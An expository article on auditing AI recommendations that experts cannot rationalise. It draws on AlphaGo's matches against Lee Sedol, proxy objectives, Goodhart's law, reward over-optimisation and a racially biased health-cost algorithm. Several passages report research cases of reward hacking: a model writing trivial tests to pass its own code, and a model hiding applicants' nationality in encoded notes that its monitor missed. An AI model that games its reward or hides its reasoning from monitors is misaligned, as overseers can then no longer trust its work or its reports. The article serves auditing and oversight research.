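# Explaining and auditing AI outputs that domain experts cannot rationalise

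## When experts can find no reason for what an AI recommends

AI systems sometimes recommend a move, treatment, design or proof that the best-qualified experts cannot make sense of. The recommendation may be a mistake, a good way of reaching the wrong goal, or right for a reason no expert had noticed. Auditing it means working out which. The standard example is a Go match in March 2016, when a program played a baffling move that was strong and, three days later, a series of baffling moves that were bad.

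In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of it than the other. AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, then one of the best professionals in the world. On move 37 of game two, it placed a black stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to a white stone on the fourth. Players had generally avoided that exchange because it gives the opponent solid territory along the side. Kahn (2019) reported in *Learning to love the bot* that commentators at first assumed the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. But DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2026), said in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it.

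In game four, commentators immediately admired Lee's move 78. AlphaGo answered it badly and then made a series of moves that nobody could explain. These moves were mistakes, and AlphaGo resigned, but the match report from Techyes (2016) describes commentators wondering during the game whether they were mistakes or more of the strange strategies that had worked all week.

The experts were puzzled both times, so their puzzlement did not show which kind of move they were seeing. Other signals were no more useful. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, traces the often-quoted figure of 1 in 10,000 for move 37 to a part of the program that imitates strong human players, so it estimates how likely a human was to play there and has no bearing on whether the move was good. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page gives the same figure for Lee's move 78. The program's own confidence was also misleading.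 WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes Hassabis as saying that AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances was around 70% when it made its mistake on move 79, and fell only at move 87.

Even the experts' admiration was unreliable. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional who commented on the match, went back over game four and became convinced that Lee's celebrated move 78 did not work, and that it won because AlphaGo replied wrongly (Garlock, 2016, *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*). A later review by the Go-analysis service AI Sensei, *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), supports this view, as the newer program KataGo keeps a comfortable lead after the move.

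### What counts as unexplained

An *unexplained output* is one for which qualified experts, given the same information and reasonable time, can find no adequate reason. These conditions distinguish it from several similar but more ordinary situations.

An output that is merely surprising makes sense once an expert thinks about it. A doctor may be surprised by an unusual prescription, then remember the drug interaction that justifies it. In other cases, the experts lack data that the system had. If a radiologist has only the scan and the system also had last week's blood test, the remedy is to show the radiologist the blood test.

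Opacity is also a separate matter, because an opaque system's output can still be fully explained. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a chess program that sacrifices its queen and can show that the sacrifice forces checkmate in twelve moves. People can check those moves without understanding the program's internals.

An output that experts cannot explain at first may be explained later. Move 37 was unexplained during the game, but strong players came to understand it afterwards. This makes the term weaker than the ones Yampolskiy defends. He calls a decision unexplainable when no explanation of it can be both completely accurate and comprehensible, and he argues that advanced systems must make some decisions like that. He treats explanation as a kind of compression, because a useful explanation has to be shorter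 than the full model, and no method can shorten every possible message without losing something. His argument seems right, but it does not show that any particular treatment recommendation is one of the incompressible cases. An auditor also usually needs only a reason good enough to justify the treatment, not a completely accurate explanation.

### How training on a score leads to such outputs

AlphaGo, like most current AI systems, relies on neural networks, which are long calculations arranged in layers. Each layer takes in numbers, multiplies them by adjustable *weights*, adds up the results and passes new numbers to the next layer. The numbers the layers produce for a given input are the network's *activations*. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations differ for every board position or patient. Engineers can print all these numbers, but they have no labels, so even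 a complete printout doesn't explain why the system made a recommendation.

Developers choose a number that measures how well the network is doing, and a training procedure, rather than a person, adjusts the weights a little at a time in whatever direction improves that number. The *true objective* is what the developers and users want. The *proxy objective* is the score, label or reward that stands in for it during training.

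*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), published about six weeks before the match, described AlphaGo's training. A network first learned from 30 million positions to predict the move that a strong human had played, and it was right in 57% of the positions it had not seen before. The second stage used *reinforcement learning*, in which a system acts, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever preceded a high reward. A copy of the network played against its own earlier versions, receiving +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the game ended. It eventually won more than 80% of its games against the purely imitative network. Because nobody tells the system which individual moves are good, reinforcement learning can find moves that no human taught, and it need not leave behind any reason for them that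 a human would recognise.

A further network, the value network, learned to estimate from a position who would go on to win. During a game, a search procedure combined this estimate with the imitation network's suggestions. At each point it explored the move with the highest value of

$$Q + c \cdot \frac{P}{1+N}$$

where $Q$ is the average result of the continuations tried so far, $P$ is the probability that the imitation network gives the move, $N$ is how often the search has already tried it, and $c$ is the same for every move in the position. AlphaGo then played the move that the search had tried most often.

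Under this formula, the search can still choose a move that humans would almost never make. When $P$ is 1 in 10,000, an untried move gets the same bonus as a move with a $P$ of 50% that the search has already tried 4,999 times. Move 37 started with roughly that 1 in 10,000 probability, and the search still chose it because its continuations kept turning out well.

The same handicap may help to explain game four. If AlphaGo's search barely explored a reply as improbable as move 78, the program would have been poorly prepared for it. That would fit Lee's remark, reported by DW, that the program responded badly to an unexpected move. This is a guess. Garlock reports that the day after the game, top members of the DeepMind team, who had full access to the program, were still trying to understand what had gone wrong.

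### Insight, error and proxy exploitation

Suppose a hospital uses a system that recommends drug doses for heart patients about to go home. Its developers wanted patients to live longer, but survival takes years to measure, so they trained the system on whether patients stay out of hospital for the next 30 days. For one 70-year-old woman, it recommends half the usual dose of a standard drug. Her cardiologists read the same record the system used and can find no reason for the lower dose.

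The recommendation might be an *insight*, which serves the true objective for a reason experts had not recognised. Perhaps her particular mix of age and kidney function makes the usual dose dangerous, and nobody has yet described the pattern. It might be an *error*, which fails even by the proxy objective because the system misjudged the case. Perhaps the training records held few patients like her, and she will be back within a fortnight on half the dose. Or it might be *proxy exploitation*, which scores well on the proxy objective but badly on the true one. Perhaps the lower dose prevents the dizzy spells that bring people back in the first month but makes her more likely to die within two years. Researchers call this *reward hacking* when the system was trained by reinforcement learning.

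In all three cases the hospital sees a halved dose and puzzled cardiologists, but it should respond very differently to each. If the recommendation is an insight, overruling it harms the patient, so the hospital should follow it and find out which other patients it applies to. Kahn points out that managers who resolve never to abandon common sense would have ruled out move 37. He also asks how a company board would tell move 37 from the errors that crashed two Boeing 737 Max aircraft, whose automated controls had acted on faulty sensor data.

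If the recommendation is an error, the hospital should overrule it and look for similar patients whom the system also gets wrong. More records of such patients will probably help, since the system's only fault is that it is not yet good enough at its task.

If the problem is proxy exploitation, more training on the same score will probably make it worse. The system is already good at the task its developers set, but that was the wrong task. The developers have to change the score, and the hospital has to review past recommendations that nobody questioned, because the same score shaped those too.

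The evidence that is easiest to collect doesn't distinguish an insight from proxy exploitation, the two verdicts that most need separating. Suppose the hospital waits 30 days and checks how many patients on the halved dose came back. A high number points to error, but we would expect a low number from an insight and from proxy exploitation alike.

This has happened in experiments. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had a language model write tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. The reward checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. It earned a high reward, but its code did poorly on a separate set of thorough tests.

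### Faithful explanations and rationalisations

Someone will eventually offer a reason for an unexplained output. That reason may be a *faithful explanation*, which identifies what caused the output, or a *rationalisation*, which is plausible but need not describe the cause.

Move 37 shows how easily the reason a move worked can differ from the reason the AI played it. Hassabis describes the move as a display of incredible foresight, given where the stone stood a hundred moves later. But Dean explains that AlphaGo's search looked only a limited number of moves ahead and judged the resulting positions with the value network and fast, rough simulations of the rest of the game. It may never have examined anything like the fight in which the stone eventually mattered. The value network may simply have rated positions highly when similar ones had tended to precede wins in training. If so, foresight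 is a reasonable account of why the move worked but a poor account of why AlphaGo played it.

A rationalisation can still be useful. If one of the cardiologists suggests that the woman's kidneys clear the drug slowly, and a test confirms it, that is a good reason to lower her dose, however the system reached its recommendation. But before trusting the system with the next patient, one would need to know whether the recommendation depended on kidney function or on something like which ward filed the record.

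Shortened explanations carry a similar risk. Yampolskiy imagines a lending system that weighs a hundred facts about an applicant but explains its decision by only the top one or two. Those may have counted, but so did the others, and without the others the decision could have been different. He adds that people do much the same. In experiments, split-brain patients often made up explanations for what they had already done.

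### Why Go is the easy case

In Go the proxy objective and the true objective are the same, because the rules define winning exactly and AlphaGo was rewarded for winning. A move that experts cannot explain must therefore be an insight or an error, not proxy exploitation. Farquhar and colleagues make this point about move 37, which they say was a very good move, but only because the reward in Go is perfectly specified.

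People can still misread a Go program's moves if they are wrong about its objective. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin, so it would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by twenty. Late in game two, it made a move that commentators thought looked like a blunder because it seemed to give Lee a way back. A program that is already winning and ignores the margin has little reason to avoid such a move.

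Moves in Go are also easy to check, because anyone can set up the position again and have strong programs play it out a thousand times, at almost no cost and without harming anyone. A single result proves little. Lee won game four with a move that probably should not have worked, and AlphaGo won game five after an early move that Hassabis said that day looked like a mistake but could have been creative (*AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, 2016).

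A doctor cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, and the result that matters may take years to arrive. The score is also more open to doubt than a win at Go. A lender can train a system on whether borrowers repay but also want it to ignore nationality. Another of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments used simulated loan applications in which nationality did affect repayment. A language model learned to record the applicant's nationality in its notes in a hidden form that a monitor missed, and to use it in the final decision. In research, the score might be reviewers' ratings, and training on those rewards whatever persuades reviewers, even if it is unsound.

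Farquhar and colleagues argue that when the reward might be wrong, an incomprehensible strategy may be one that humans never discovered or a bad one that the reward mistakenly favours. In their view, nobody should assume that people can tell which it is, or even notice that the question has come up. They propose training systems to keep to strategies that their overseers understand, and accept that this would also rule out incomprehensible strategies that happen to be very good.

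## Checking what the system was trained to maximise

An auditor can examine a system's objective without understanding its output. The objective is a score that developers defined, usually in code, and applied to every patient or position. If it rewards the wrong thing, the auditor has grounds to distrust a strange recommendation. Even if the score is well chosen, the auditor can use simple statistics to judge how far to trust its highest values.

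### Writing down the two objectives

The auditor writes one statement of the proxy objective, another of the true objective, and a list of the cases where they part. For the hospital whose system halved a 70-year-old woman's dose, the work might go like this:

1. Copy the proxy objective from the training code or data specification, because product descriptions leave too much out. "Stays out of hospital for 30 days" might cover only returns to the same hospital. It might also count a patient who dies at home on day ten as a success, since she never came back.
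2. Write the true objective as something a person could measure for at least some past patients, even if slowly or at some expense. Survival at two years would do here.
3. List the ways to raise the proxy without helping patients, and the ways to help patients that the proxy misses. Nurses and billing staff may know more of these than the developers do.
4. Find out how much data the developers used to fit the score, and how many candidate outputs the system compares before it recommends one.
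5. Take past patients with similar proxy scores and compare how they really fared, especially at the top of the scale and between groups whose records might differ.

*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes a design-stage version of this check, which is whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. Its authors piloted the checklist on models of 30-day hospital readmission.

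Sometimes there is no simple formula to copy. Developers of language models often use a *reward model*, a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers. It is meant to score answers by what people prefer, but it may have learned something else. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) shows a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. An auditor can find such a flaw only by testing the reward model. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tests AI judges in this way before they are used in training, to predict which of their known flaws the trained system will exploit.

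### Why the top score is usually too high

Suppose the proxy score $U$ of each candidate is its true value $V$ plus an error $E$:

$$U = V + E$$

Let $V$ and $E$ be independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero. The average candidate then has a true value of zero, and the error is as likely to raise a candidate's score as to lower it. But the errors no longer cancel out once somebody picks the highest score, because the top candidate usually has both an above-average true value and an error that raised its score.

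To see how much of the winning score is real, look for the fraction $k$ that makes $V - kU$ uncorrelated with $U$. Because $E$ is independent of $V$, the covariance of $V$ and $U$ is just $\text{var}(V)$, so $k$ must equal $\text{var}(V)$ divided by $\text{var}(U)$. With normal variables, no correlation means independence, so knowing $U$ gives no information about $V - kU$, which averages zero. It follows that

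$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U] = \frac{\text{var}(V)}{\text{var}(V)+\text{var}(E)}\; U$$

The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution with variance 1 averages about 3.24 above the mean. If $V$ has variance 1, that is the expected gain in true value from picking the best of 1,000 candidates with a perfect measure. If $E$ also has variance 1, then $U$ has variance 2, and the highest proxy score is about 3.24 × √2, or 4.58. The expected true value of that candidate is half its score, 2.29. If the error variance is 4, the highest score rises to about 7.25, but the expected true value is only a fifth of that, 1.45. Anyone who compared the two systems by their highest scores would therefore prefer the worse one.

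The fraction $k$ is also the squared correlation between the proxy and the true value, so an auditor can estimate it from past cases where both are known. With a correlation of 0.7, the auditor keeps about half of the score's distance from average, and with a correlation of 0.45, which might look respectable in a validation report, about a fifth.

In this model, the candidate with the highest score is still the best choice. With equal variances, searching a million candidates instead of 1,000 raises the winner's expected true value from 2.29 to about 3.44, and the expected error in its score grows by the same amount. So ordinary noise inflates the top scores, but it doesn't make a larger search counterproductive.

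### When a few errors are enormous

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution but much less rare under a *heavy-tailed* one, where the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. A database might have heavy-tailed errors if someone occasionally types a lab result in the wrong units, making it a thousand times too high.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove how much difference this makes. In their theorem, $V$ and $E$ are still independent and $V$ has a finite mean. The error is *subexponential*, a slightly stricter condition than heavy-tailed, and large true values are sufficiently rarer than large errors. Then

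$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid V+E \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

As the threshold $t$ rises, the candidates that clear it become no better, on average, than candidates picked at random. A companion theorem shows that if the tails of the errors shrink faster than any exponential, as those of normal errors do, and $V$ has no upper limit, the expected true value rises without bound.

A candidate's score is the sum of its quality and an error. With normal errors, an error of 10 is so much rarer than an error of 5 that a very high score usually comes from a good candidate and a lucky error together. With heavy-tailed errors, an enormous score most likely comes from a single enormous error, and the candidate's quality hardly matters.

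If true values have variance 1 and errors are normal with variance 3, the expected true value is a quarter of the score, so it is 2.5 at a score of 10 and 5 at a score of 20. If the errors instead follow Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has the same variance but heavier tails, the expected true value is about 0.4 at a score of 10 and 0.2 at a score of 20. The higher score is then weaker evidence of a high true value than the lower one.

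An auditor can plot past scores to see which shape their distribution resembles, although a sample of ordinary cases contains few extremes. Kwa and colleagues did this for two open reward models, using 30,000 strings of random text and 16,000 pieces of text from a language model. Most of the scores looked roughly normal, and one set was ambiguous. They also searched for text that would score unusually high and found no extremely high scores. But they could search only a tiny part of the possible text, so they don't rule out heavy tails.

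### Wrong targets and scores the system can change

These failures are known as *Goodhart's law*, usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating it and Marilyn Strathern with making it popular.

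David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four variants, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. *Regressional* Goodhart is the selection effect derived above, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates with picking a basketball team by height alone. In *extremal* Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal over the normal range but not at the extremes. In *causal* Goodhart, the two are correlated, but raising the proxy does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) suggests answer length as an example. Informative answers may tend to be both longer and better, but a system rewarded for length can add words without adding information. In *adversarial* Goodhart, somebody or something games the proxy.

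For an audit, the most useful distinction is between a noisy measure of the right target and an accurate measure of the wrong one. More data and better measurement shrink the selection effect, but they don't correct a wrong target. Even if the hospital recorded 30-day returns perfectly for ten million patients, the score would still leave out what happens to them in the second year.

The equation $U = V + E$ assumes that the errors already exist when the system chooses, but a system that can influence its own score can create new ones. Suppose the hospital's system also drafts the notes that staff use to classify return visits. Training could then favour wording that leads staff to record a readmission as a short observation stay, an error that would raise the system's score. The language model in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment did something similar when it wrote trivial tests for its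 own code. A correlation estimated from older records would not reveal this problem, because staff made those records before the system could influence them. The hospital would need a score that the system cannot affect, which is harder to arrange when the system works over several steps.

### What happens when training pushes harder on a proxy

Researchers call it *over-optimisation* when raising the proxy score makes true performance worse. In the standard experiment, Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, because real human judgements are too expensive to collect for every answer. They trained a proxy reward model on the gold model's preferences, then optimised answers against the proxy while tracking the gold score.

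Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by *KL divergence*, which is how far the new system's output probabilities have moved from the original system's. For the method of generating $N$ answers and keeping the one with the best proxy score, the divergence is usually given as $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers. The gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of the divergence, then stalled or fell. They warned that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy actively, so the curves might not hold for more capable systems.

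The fall needs explaining, because independent normal errors would not produce one. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in reward models depend on the true value. They give an example in which true values are normal with variance 1, and the proxy is exactly right for every candidate more than one standard deviation from average. For the mediocre candidates in between, it has normal errors with variance 4. These errors average zero at every true value, so the proxy looks unbiased. But they are so spread out that almost all the highest scores go to mediocre candidates with large positive errors. However hard one selects, the expected true value ends up no more than one standard deviation above average. Performance can even fall if whatever earns the undeserved score also does harm. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this happens in reward models but say it needs more research. Heavy-tailed errors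 could also produce a fall, even if they were harmless and independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues leave open the possibility that the reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiment had such errors.

The effect of a proxy's errors also depends heavily on whether they fall among the best answers or the rest. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares a proxy that reverses the ranking of the best answers with one that misgrades the rest. With the first, performance can look acceptable under light optimisation and then collapse under heavier optimisation. When the proxy ranks only the top 10% or so correctly, performance soon approaches the best possible. Good average accuracy is therefore weak reassurance about a system that always picks its highest-scoring option, so the auditor has to test the scorer on the kind of output that gets picked.

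Not every flawed proxy leads to disaster. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding a constant to the true reward makes the numbers wrong but leaves the ranking perfect. It also cites work by Khalaf and colleagues in which performance may improve throughout, fall immediately, or fall and then recover, depending on conditions. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimising is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal. Still, it is hard to guarantee that a proxy cannot be hacked. On a definition by Skalse and colleagues, a non-trivial proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the ways a system could behave in the same order as the true reward.

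Data on the proxy's quality can at least suggest how hard to push. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion adjustable weights to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and trained proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion weights on those labels. They then selected the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. In their theory, the gain in true reward can be no larger than

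$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward, $K$ is the permitted divergence, $M$ is the number of labelled comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Data helps very slowly under this formula. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of $\log M$ by only 40%. The formula also suggests that the number of candidates should grow, at most, roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. Searching much harder than that risks optimising the proxy's mistakes.

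Their measured peaks fit this square-root pattern closely, but for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fit almost as well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The gold model is also a stand-in for people, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work. I trust the general lesson about limited data more than the exact curve.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a much worse result from reinforcement learning. The developers trained a language model on legal reasoning with a proxy reward that kept rising, but accuracy on 320 problems held back from training fell by 43 percentage points. The trained model got 141 problems wrong that it had previously got right, and got only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. The drop started early in the 476-step run. In a smaller test on 84 problems, accuracy fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45. Meanwhile,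 the answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon, and a measure of how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98. This is one run with one reward, but the pattern is worrying for an auditor because the answers looked more expert as they became less accurate.

People can cause the same problem without retraining a system by rewriting its instructions and keeping whichever version scores best. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a case from Wahi (2026) in which a system was scored on how well its stated reasons matched the expected ones. A new version of the instructions raised that score from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the vocabulary of the expected reasons, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

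### The health algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known audit of a system trained on the wrong target concerns software that American health systems use to find patients for extra-care programmes. These programmes give people with complex illnesses more attention from nurses and doctors, and places are scarce. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used.

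A large teaching hospital gave the researchers unusually good access, supplying the risk scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, the software's inputs, its training target and the patients' later health records. Patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered whether to enrol those between the 55th and 97th. The software did not use race as an input.

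The auditors first compared the health of patients with the same score and found that Black patients were sicker than White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

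They then checked the score against what it was designed to predict, the patient's medical costs in the following year. The software predicted these costs accurately for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and in the top 5% the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An audit that checked only this would have passed the software.

The problem was that Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to barriers that keep poorer patients from getting care, and to differences in how Black patients and the health system interact, including lower trust and doctors' biases. The software correctly predicted that Black patients would cost less, but the programme treated this as a sign that they needed less help.

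To see how much this mattered, the auditors simulated replacing healthier White patients above the programme's threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and White patients closest to the threshold were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only the *label*, the outcome the model learns to predict. They tested each model on the third of the data they had kept out of training. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model rated highest.

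| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group that would get help, even though all three models were reasonably good at predicting all three outcomes.

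Doctors did not correct much of this. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Enrolling patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant in Obermeyer and colleagues' test. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9%. Each doctor saw individual patients with plausible scores, and the flaw only became obvious when the auditors compared thousands of them.

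The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer kept the same inputs and training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

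A count of chronic conditions is still a proxy. An illness must be diagnosed before it appears in the records, so people with poor access to doctors may look healthier than they are. The programme was also meant to help the patients who would benefit most, and the audit followed the industry in assuming that these were the sickest. An auditor should expect to compare several imperfect labels rather than find a perfect one. This comparison does not always need much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* returned to the cost example with 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, and its method could still identify the least biased of the three labels.

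### Applying this to a single recommendation

Suppose the hospital finds a correlation of 0.45 between its proxy and two-year survival, and the woman's half dose has a proxy score of 7.25 in the normal model above. The dose's expected true value is 1.45, with a standard deviation of about 0.9. There is roughly a 5% chance that it is worse than an average candidate, and a 3% chance that it is truly among the best one in a thousand. If the correlation were 0.7 and the score 4.58, the chance of it being worse than average would be under 0.1%, and the chance of it being among the best one in a thousand would be about 13%. The cardiologists should ask for much more independent evidence in the first case than in the second.

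These percentages describe all the recommendations with the same score, so the cardiologists cannot use them to determine which sort this one is. Proof that the target is wrong wouldn't settle that either, because a dose chosen only to prevent readmissions within a month might also help the woman live longer. Even a perfect target wouldn't show that the recommendation is right, since AlphaGo had one and still blundered in game four. The training code shows what the developers rewarded, which may differ from what the system learned to pursue.

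## Finding the outputs that experts cannot justify

The hospital's system recommends doses for thousands of heart patients, but the cardiologists have time to study perhaps a few dozen cases. Asking staff to report anything strange is an unreliable way to choose those cases, because a doctor who sees a recommendation before forming her own view may persuade herself that it is right, or may overrule it without reporting it.

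### Blind review

In a blind review, experts decide what they would do before they see the system's answer. An auditor could run one like this:

1. Draw past cases at random and give several experts exactly the information that the system had.
2. Have each expert record a decision, and how confident they are in it, without consulting the others.
3. Show the experts a dose for the same patient and ask for the best reason they can find for it. Some doses come from the system, some from other doctors and some from a random draw, and the experts do not know which.
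4. Ask a second group, who also don't know where each dose came from, whether the reasons are adequate.

The random doses measure how easily these experts can justify any dose. Suppose the second group accepts the reasons given for 90% of the doses that doctors prescribed and 30% of the random ones. An accepted reason is then only three times as likely for a real prescription as for a random dose. If the experts could justify 80% of the random doses, an accepted reason would barely help distinguish real prescriptions from random doses. The review uses past cases, so no patient receives a random dose.

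### How often experts disagree with one another

An auditor needs to know how often experts disagree with each other before interpreting how often they disagree with the system. If two cardiologists choose different doses for 30% of patients, a system that differs from a typical cardiologist on 32% of patients does so about as often as another cardiologist would.

Raw agreement can be misleading when one choice is very common. Suppose each of two doctors prescribes the usual dose to 80% of patients and a lower dose to the rest. If they chose at random in those proportions, they would still agree 68% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

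$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Doctors who agreed on 76% of patients would have a kappa of only 0.25, or a quarter of the possible improvement over chance.

Experts can also agree because they make the same mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024), computing and electronics students judged whether programs were correct. Different students' verdicts on the same program correlated at 0.63 with each other, but only at 0.49 with whether the program worked.

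For a single patient, the spread of the panel's decisions matters most. An AI's recommendation of a half dose deserves more attention if all five cardiologists independently chose the full dose than if two of them chose a lower one.

### When experts know something the system does not

An output does not count as unexplained if experts disagree with it because they have noticed something that nobody recorded. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test for whether experts are using information that an algorithm lacks.

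The test pairs patients who are identical in everything the algorithm takes into account. If doctors treat the two differently, and identify the one in danger more often than chance would allow, they must be using information the algorithm does not use. The test estimates what chance would allow by randomly swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair, with a 50% probability. It repeats this for the whole set 1,000 times and counts how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones.

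Alur and colleagues applied this to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Emergency doctors decided whether to admit each patient or send them home. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk, uses nine facts about a patient, including pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. An admission counted as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. Sending a patient home counted as a mistake if the patient died or came back within 30 days.

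The doctors were less accurate than the score. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% had one of these bad outcomes, and 55% of their decisions were correct. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been correct 60% of the time and caught 98% of the patients who needed admission, compared with the doctors' 99%.

Even so, the doctors knew something that the score left out. Among 500 pairs of identical patients, both the decisions and the outcomes differed in 23, and the doctors had admitted the right patient in 21 of those. Without extra information, they would do at least that well about 3 times in 100,000. Alur and colleagues mention that doctors might ask about blood thinners, which the score does not include.

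Overruling doctors can therefore be a mistake even when a system beats them on average. But the 23 informative pairs don't show how much the extra information helps, or for which patients. The test also becomes difficult when a system uses hundreds of inputs, because few patients match on all of them. An auditor can instead pair patients who get the same prediction from a particular model, which tests whether the doctors add anything to that model.

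The test does not account for the effect of experts' decisions on the outcome, which is a more serious limitation for the hospital. A dose is meant to change what happens to the patient, so the test suits predictions, such as who will be readmitted, better than choices of treatment.

### Predicting what an expert would choose

Blind review is slow and easily misses rare outputs. If one recommendation in 500 is unexplained, a random sample of 100 has an 82% chance of containing none. A faster method is to train a second model to predict what experts would choose and run it on every case.

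For a case $x$ and a recommended action $a$, the auditor needs the probability $p(a \mid x)$ that an expert would choose $a$, and the difference

$$\Delta = Q(x,a) - Q(x,h)$$

where $Q$ is the system's own score and $h$ is the choice the second model considers most likely for an expert. The auditor flags the case if $p$ is very low and $\Delta$ is high. If $\Delta$ is close to zero, the system sees little difference between its recommendation and the experts' usual choice, so the hospital loses little, by the system's own reckoning, if it follows the experts.

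The 1-in-10,000 figure for move 37 came from a model of this kind, AlphaGo's imitation network. A Go board has 361 points, so moves with a probability of 1 in 10,000 each could together make up as much as 3.6% of human play. The right threshold therefore depends on how many options there are.

Chess gives a good idea of how well such models work. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of networks that each learned from players at one skill level. Strong chess programs are poor substitutes for it. No version of Stockfish or Leela matched more than about 46% of human moves at any skill level. Maia matched as many even in its worst case, when a version trained on much stronger players predicted the moves of weak ones. Adding the search that makes chess programs strong made Maia's predictions worse.

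*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate networks with one model for all skill levels. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) then introduced Maia-3, which predicted 57.1% of moves in 884,049 positions from online games, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia. A model that misses over 40% of moves can still be useful for flagging, as long as the moves it gives a very low probability are rare.

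The model's probabilities are less reliable in situations missing from its training data. Maia-3's developers discarded all positions after a player's clock first fell below 30 seconds. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) found that a model that also received clock information was 1.3 percentage points more accurate than Maia-3 overall, and 4.9 points more accurate when players were critically short of time. Similarly, a hospital's model trained on routine appointments might flag doses that are normal in an emergency.

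It also matters whose choices the model learned from. *Matilda* (2026) points out that the Maia models describe the population at a given skill level and do not capture how strong players or individuals depart from it. A model trained on ordinary doctors' decisions could flag something that a few specialists do every day. In Go, KataGo's human-imitation network takes the players' strength and era into account. Era matters because a move that looked bizarre in 2015 may be familiar to people who have since studied AlphaGo.

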